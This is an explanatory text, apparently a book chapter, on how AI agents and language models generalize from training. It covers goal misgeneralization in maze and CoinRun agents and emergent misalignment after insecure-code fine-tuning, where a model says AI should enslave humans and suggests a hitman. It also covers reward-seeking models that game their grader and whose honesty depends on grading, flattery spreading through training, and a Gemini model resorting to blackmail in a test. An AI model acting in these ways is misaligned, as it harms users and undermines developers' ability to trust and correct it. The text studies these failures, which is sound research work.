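If the rewards fit several goals equally well, an agent's choice between them reveals its inductive bias. The earlier maze agent, trained on yellow lines, seemed to prefer colour to shape when it chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and testing them over 10 million episodes.

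Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed that the original study's comparison was unfair. The software shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent received it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, and most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line.

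The explanation is that computers store a picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. A green line on a black background is invisible in the red channel, so an agent that relies on red sees only the gem, while one that relies on green sees both objects and can choose the line. When the researchers offered a red line and a green line, roughly half the agents chose each.

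An agent's choice between those two lines explained 56% of the variation in whether it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. A few agents behaved in ways that no simple account predicted. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The agents in each experiment differed only in their *random seed*, which sets the starting weights and the selection of training levels.

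"Colour or shape" was thus partly the wrong question, because it described the options as people see them. If training does not distinguish red from green, an ideal learner stays uncertain between them, but many of the trained agents strongly preferred one, and which one depended on the seed.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents on either one goal or two in succession. The goals were objects such as red crosses and black diamonds. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including some with new colours and shapes. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score.

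In these mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Both sets of agents used the same general type of image network, so this type of network has no fixed preference between shape and colour. The images of these mazes were 128 by 128 pixels, which may have made shapes easier to see.

Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Brown and Young model this by assigning a value to every colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value, and training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a target. In a simplified version with a target of 4 and all features learned equally fast, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, red already supplies half of the target, so red rises to 3 and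 cross only to 1, while diamond stays at 2. The agent would then tend to choose a diamond over a cross of the same colour, even though it trained on the cross more recently.

The full model, with 57 parameters shared by all agents, predicted the preferences of 298 agents, including some trained with a second object as a distraction. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also successfully predicted the preferences of those with two. The order of training had a real but small effect, and a model that ignored it did almost as well. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so they could not measure the effect of the random seed, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found could be large.

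Keeping an old goal is not obviously a mistake. Unless the second stage included both objects, nothing in it showed that the first object had stopped being valuable. An ideal learner could not tell from the rewards whether the designers meant the new goal to replace the old one or add to it.

### Asking when the goals are tied

New levels can show that two goals no longer coincide, even if those levels provide no rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to go for the coin when it continued learning from levels where the coin had been moved, though it received no information about reward there. Such levels cannot change the odds between "reach the coin" and "go right", because they do not show which one earns points. The agent's choice of the coin must therefore have come from the bias of its learning method, which happened to match what the designers wanted.

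An agent that knows its training fits two goals equally well could ask which one is intended. Suppose the goals are equally probable, the agent can pursue only one, and pursuing the right one is worth 1 point. Choosing at random is worth 0.5 points on average, so asking is better if it loses less than 0.5 points. If one goal has a probability of 95%, asking is worth at most 0.05 points. But if pursuing the wrong goal would do damage worth 10 points, acting on the more probable goal is worth only 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 points on average, and asking is worth up to 0.55 points. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar rule, that an agent should hand a decision to an expert when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's plus the loss from making the query.

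If nobody is available to ask, doing nothing may be best. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies agents that can always abstain for a reward of 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. If two goals are equally likely, and acting earns 1 under one but loses 10 under the other, the expected reward for acting is −4.5, so a reasonable learner would abstain.

These calculations assume that the agent knows about the tie. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the data and deferring to a person when the models disagree. They warn that requiring unanimous agreement may make the system too cautious. Under that requirement, a learner that considered every possible rule would never act, because some rules would disagree about every new input. So even the decision to defer depends on a prior about which goals are worth considering.

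In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent request help from a second agent trained on levels where the coin had been moved. When the first agent was unsure which action to take, the second chose for it. This improved performance, but most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. It rarely asked for help when it met the coin in an unexpected place. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when unsure, probably because some random requests came early enough to be useful.

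To find out why, the researchers trained separate programs on the moved-coin levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. A program given the game's picture requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was not. A program given only the agent's internal state requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. That may be too strong, because the agents in Langosco and colleagues' study collected the coin more often than chance. But an agent that barely represents the coin cannot be properly uncertain about whether the coin is its goal.

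Other proposals use different signals to decide when to ask for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks when its situation is too different from those it has seen. A misplaced coin changes only a few pixels, so a simple measure of difference might miss it. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) averages over many models of its environment and follows a mentor when its expected reward falls too low. This could help if the coin is the goal in some of those models, but an agent certain that going right is the goal would expect its full reward and keep going right.

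Agents can also learn to ask unnecessary questions. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown quantities before doing a sum. When they gave it sums with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it often asked a needless question first, like "What's 6?" Every example included questions, so the examples fitted "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first" equally well. But the instructions told the model to give the answer once it knew all the values, so in this case it had the evidence to choose correctly between the two rules.

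## Character and motives that language models infer from training

Training examples can leave open what kind of assistant a language model should be, much as CoinRun's levels left open which goal the agent should pursue. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when GPT-4o was *fine-tuned*, or trained further on a smaller set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired an ordinary programming request with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband.

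The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralization because the harmful answers cover many subjects and do not seem to serve a single goal.

### Rates and controls

Betley and colleagues asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to rate how harmful each answer was and to discard incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers chose the questions, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get a misaligned answer.

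Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Models fine-tuned to obey harmful requests did not show it either. They obeyed such requests afterwards, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused them. The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for educational purposes. These models did not become similarly misaligned. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intent the examples seem to reveal, not just on their content.

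### What the code reveals about its author

An ideal observer could reach the same conclusion. Suppose it considers three kinds of author: one helpful, one hostile, and one helpful except when writing code. The helpful author leaves a security flaw in 5% of replies to ordinary requests, and the other two in 95%. These rates and the starting probabilities in the first row of the table are invented.

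| Flawed replies seen | Helpful | Hostile | Helpful except with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 83% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 90% | 9% |
| 6,000 | 0% | 91% | 9% |

Three unexplained flaws are enough to make a hostile author the best explanation. A merely careless author soon becomes improbable too. If half of a careless programmer's replies had flaws, twenty flawed replies in a row would occur about once in a million.

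When the user asks for insecure code to use in a class, all three authors would supply it, so the same code is no longer evidence against the author. The likelihoods are equal, and the probabilities stay at their starting values however many examples the observer sees.

But in every row, the hostile author remains ten times as likely as the one with a single exception. Both hypotheses predict the training examples equally well, so the preference for general hostility comes entirely from the prior. This case is therefore "undetermined", one of the five outcomes for a surprising behaviour. The prior may well be sensible, since people who secretly sabotage code are probably not kind and honest in everything else. Checking it would require counting both kinds of author in the text the model learned from.

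The model's behaviour fits this account only loosely. An observer who was 91% sure the author was hostile should give hostile answers much more than 20% of the time. Format also matters more than the account suggests. When Betley and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models to answer inside a Python code template, misaligned answers became more common, even in models that had shown none before. A hostile person would not become kinder when the conversation moved away from code. The observer could allow for an author who is hostile mainly in contexts like the training examples, but that hypothesis is closer to the narrow exception.

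Training on the examples and reading them in a prompt also have different effects. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, a referee notes that the effect does not appear when the model reads such examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The same examples should support the same inference in both cases. A prompt usually has room for far fewer than 6,000 examples, but an ideal observer with the priors above would need only a few.

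### Other explanations for the spread

The control with the stated reason may have left the model's character unchanged because the original model would probably already write insecure code when a teacher asked for it, so fine-tuning on those examples had little to change. One way to test this would be to continue that training until the weights had moved as far as in the main experiment. If the model's character still did not change, the inference would be the better explanation.

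*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to fine-tuning that erodes a model's safety training. Two findings by Betley and colleagues suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The models fine-tuned on insecure code still refused harmful requests, one of the main things safety training teaches. The effect also appeared in the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant, so it had no such safety training to lose. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version did. The comparison is rough because the base model replied to everything with code. The researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task and then decide which malicious answers were more than insecure code.

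A model may also pick up traits from the model that wrote its training data, even when the data do not visibly express them. This is called *subliminal learning*, and it complicates the interpretation of a second experiment by Betley and colleagues. They told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 of the results. The new model became misaligned, most clearly when questions imitated the format of the training data. Fine-tuning on numbers that GPT-4o produced with a helpful instruction, or with no instruction, had almost no effect.

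The evil sequences often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, so an observer could have inferred a hostile author from them. But the teacher and the student started from the same weights, so subliminal learning could also have occurred. Fine-tuning an unrelated model on the same numbers would help to separate these explanations, because 666 would have the same associations in that model, but subliminal learning should not occur.

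Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that traits can depend on the teacher in more realistic training too. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that confused dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the replies removed these traits, but deleting the prompts and replies did not. They list seven possible reasons why filtering the data fails. One is the persona selection model, under which the model infers from training what sort of assistant would have given the replies. They do not know which features of the remaining data carry the traits.

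### Why the narrow rule is harder to learn

If the training examples fit both a narrow and a broad rule, the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied this preference directly in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They first had to show that a model could learn the narrow rule. To do this, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice with an added penalty for any change in behaviour on other subjects, as they describe in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an online account of the work. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally.

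The model could therefore have learned the narrow rule, but ordinary training did not produce it. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad rule was more stable and more efficient. According to a summary in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, the broad rule also consistently had a lower loss on the narrow task. One would expect the broad rule to be simpler, but its lower loss is surprising because a model that is bad at everything has no obvious advantage in imitating bad medical advice.

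A reader of the online account suggested that a narrow rule needs a gate, which detects medical questions and switches the bad behaviour on, and that this gate sometimes fails. The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next word, so even rare failures can noticeably raise the average loss. Suppose both solutions normally give that word a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. If the gate fails 1% of the time, and the probability then drops to one in ten thousand, the narrow solution's average loss rises to 0.78, while the broad solution's stays at 0.69 because it has no gate. Another reader argued that a change of personality applies to every input, whereas learning a conditional rule requires the model to find a correlation between input and output.

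Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and complexity in which training eventually favours a more accurate solution over a simpler one as examples accumulate. If the broad solution is both simpler and more accurate, more examples of the same kind will never reverse the preference for it. Changing the learning rate does not seem to help either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject, and none fitted the training data at least as well while leaving the model better aligned elsewhere.

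Ease of learning and inference about an author could be two descriptions of the same preference. Hostility may be easy for a network trained on human writing to express because the network already has a compact representation of hostile people. Betley and colleagues review supporting work by other researchers, who found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated questions.

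A better test would change what a model learns first, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes one with artificial tasks. The experiment combined 8 subjects with 12 tasks, fine-tuned each model on misaligned answers for a single combination, and checked all 96. The amount of misaligned material in the original training hardly affected how widely the misalignment spread for an easy task, but for a hard one the spread relative to the local effect rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Earlier experience therefore matters in some cases. But the experiment varied how familiar the bad answers were, not how often bad behaviour in one area goes with bad behaviour in others, which is what the inference account depends on.

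Developers can also try to prevent the spread by changing the prompt, as in the control where the user asks for insecure code. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction during training that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* considers extending the method to reinforcement learning. On the inference account, the method should work only to the extent that the instruction explains the behaviour. If insecure code were still four times as probable from a hostile author as from a helpful one despite the excuse, each example would multiply the odds that the author is hostile by four.

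### Siding with the grader

Fine-tuning on examples gives a model behaviour to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores them. The model could learn to do what the user or developer wants, or to do whatever it believes the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second disposition *reward-seeking*. In one example, a model had to give a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

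Such reasoning is not a reliable measure, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief and watched the behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbook pages. For one copy, these documents stated that graders reward a certain style of programming and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

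grader gap = rate of the style when the grader likes it − rate when the other authority likes it.

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that uses the style 90% of the time whatever the documents state has a gap of zero. Making the grader's preference conflict with another authority's also rules out the possibility that the model treats the grader's preference as evidence of what everyone wants.

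The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. Gaps between other authorities stayed small, so the models had not simply become more obedient to authority in general. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not finish its task without it.

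Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models with known dispositions. After gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, learned to exploit flaws in grading, its gap for one programming style rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap moved far less in a second model that had learned such exploits less strongly. They also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks each model's gaps favoured the authority it had been trained to flatter. However, exploiting a grader does not by itself imply reward-seeking, because a model may have learned to skip difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader at all.

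The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 result comes from a single training run, so it is too early to know which features of a run produce reward-seeking.

An ideal learner would have a reason to infer that its motive should be to satisfy the grader rather than the user. A perfect grader's rewards would fit both motives equally well, but real graders make mistakes. If one task in a thousand rewards something the user did not want, 100,000 tasks include about a hundred that distinguish the two motives, and all of them are evidence for satisfying the grader. A model that learned this motive would be optimal for its trained objective, which is not the intended one. The remedy is to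 correct the rewards, since more training with the same grader would reinforce the motive.

### Which traits reinforcement spreads

A trait can also spread although no grader ever meant to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Its main term, applied to reinforcement learning, is

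change in the trait's average = size of the training step × covariance of trait and reward.

Suppose a fifth of a model's answers flatter the user, and that these earn 0.7 points on average while the others earn 0.5. The covariance between flattery and score is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, which is positive, so flattery becomes more common. Flattery need not have caused the higher scores. Perhaps the model happens to flatter in its more careful answers, and rewarding the care makes both more common. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely followed the traits they measured in language models during training.

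The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar equation to forecast a whole run of reinforcement learning from the model's behaviour at the start. If a behaviour earns *g* standard deviations more reward than the alternatives, its log-odds rise by a constant times *g* with each batch of training. With a constant of 0.01 and *g* at 0.5, a behaviour that begins in 10% of answers reaches 50% after about 440 batches, and one that begins in 1% takes about 920. A behaviour that never occurs cannot spread, because training has no examples of it to reward.

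This arithmetic has the same form as Bayes' rule, which adds the log-likelihood ratio to the prior log-odds. The starting frequency acts as the prior, and the reward advantage acts as the evidence. That evidence is about what earned reward, and the equation has no term for what the developers intended.

The forecasts in the Beam report were fairly good. After the developers fitted the constant on a single run, predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79 over 318 runs, so the predictions accounted for about 62% of the variation. However, these were gains in the components of the reward, which training targeted directly. Traits that spread by accident could be harder to forecast, since someone has to think of measuring them first.

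In its simple form, the equation assumes that rewarding one answer affects only that answer's probability. But a network uses the same weights for every task, so rewarding a habit on one task can strengthen it on another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the different training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups.

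*Physics of RL*, an earlier online essay, uses a separate toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If all the training is on one task, all of it reinforces both a rule specific to that task and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the same training is divided equally among 100 tasks, each specific rule gets only 1% of it. But if a tenth of what the general habit gains on one task carries over to every other, then on each task the habit gets 1% from that task's training and 0.1% from each of the other 99. The total is 10.9%, almost eleven times as much as the specific rule gets. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before the habit overtakes the specific rules.

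Variety gives the habit this advantage only if the specific rules carry over less well than the habit does. The toy model also assumes that thinking about the grader helps performance on average, that every attempt either is or is not reward-seeking, and that skill gained without thinking about the grader does not help attempts that involve it. The essay calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, and the last is especially doubtful, because a reward-seeker that knows a grader wants a correct proof still needs much the same mathematical skill as any other model to write one. One commenter objected that if reward-seeking depends on such skills in every environment, its benefits may not outweigh its drawbacks. The essay proposes measuring these quantities in small language models before applying the theory to large ones.

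### Predictable and acceptable generalizations

Theories of how traits spread from one subject to another have had modest success. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* mentions a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a later contest to predict the results of an experiment in which a research group trained models to show more or less of each of 24 traits and measured the effect on all 24. The winning entry, from a contestant called Quine, scored 0.36, while noise in the data limited the best possible score to 0.85. When blanks in that entry were counted as predictions of no effect, a theory based on human psychology came first with 0.30.

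The score achieved by a theory about people gives some support to the idea that models generalize by character. Even if that score rose to 0.85, it would not excuse the behaviour it predicted. A developer who could predict from the first three examples that a programming assistant would start to recommend hitmen would still not want to release it, and the model's owners would be right to call the behaviour a failure. Whether behaviour is acceptable depends on the intended use, as it did for the wolf and the dog. Prediction helps the developer choose what to change, which might be the wording of a request, a penalty for altered behaviour on other subjects, or an error in the grading.

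Good behaviour needs the same scrutiny. A model like the late version of o3 may keep a promise because it believes the grader rewards honesty. Its test answer is then predictable and acceptable, but a developer who relies on the model also needs to know what it will do when it believes nobody is grading.
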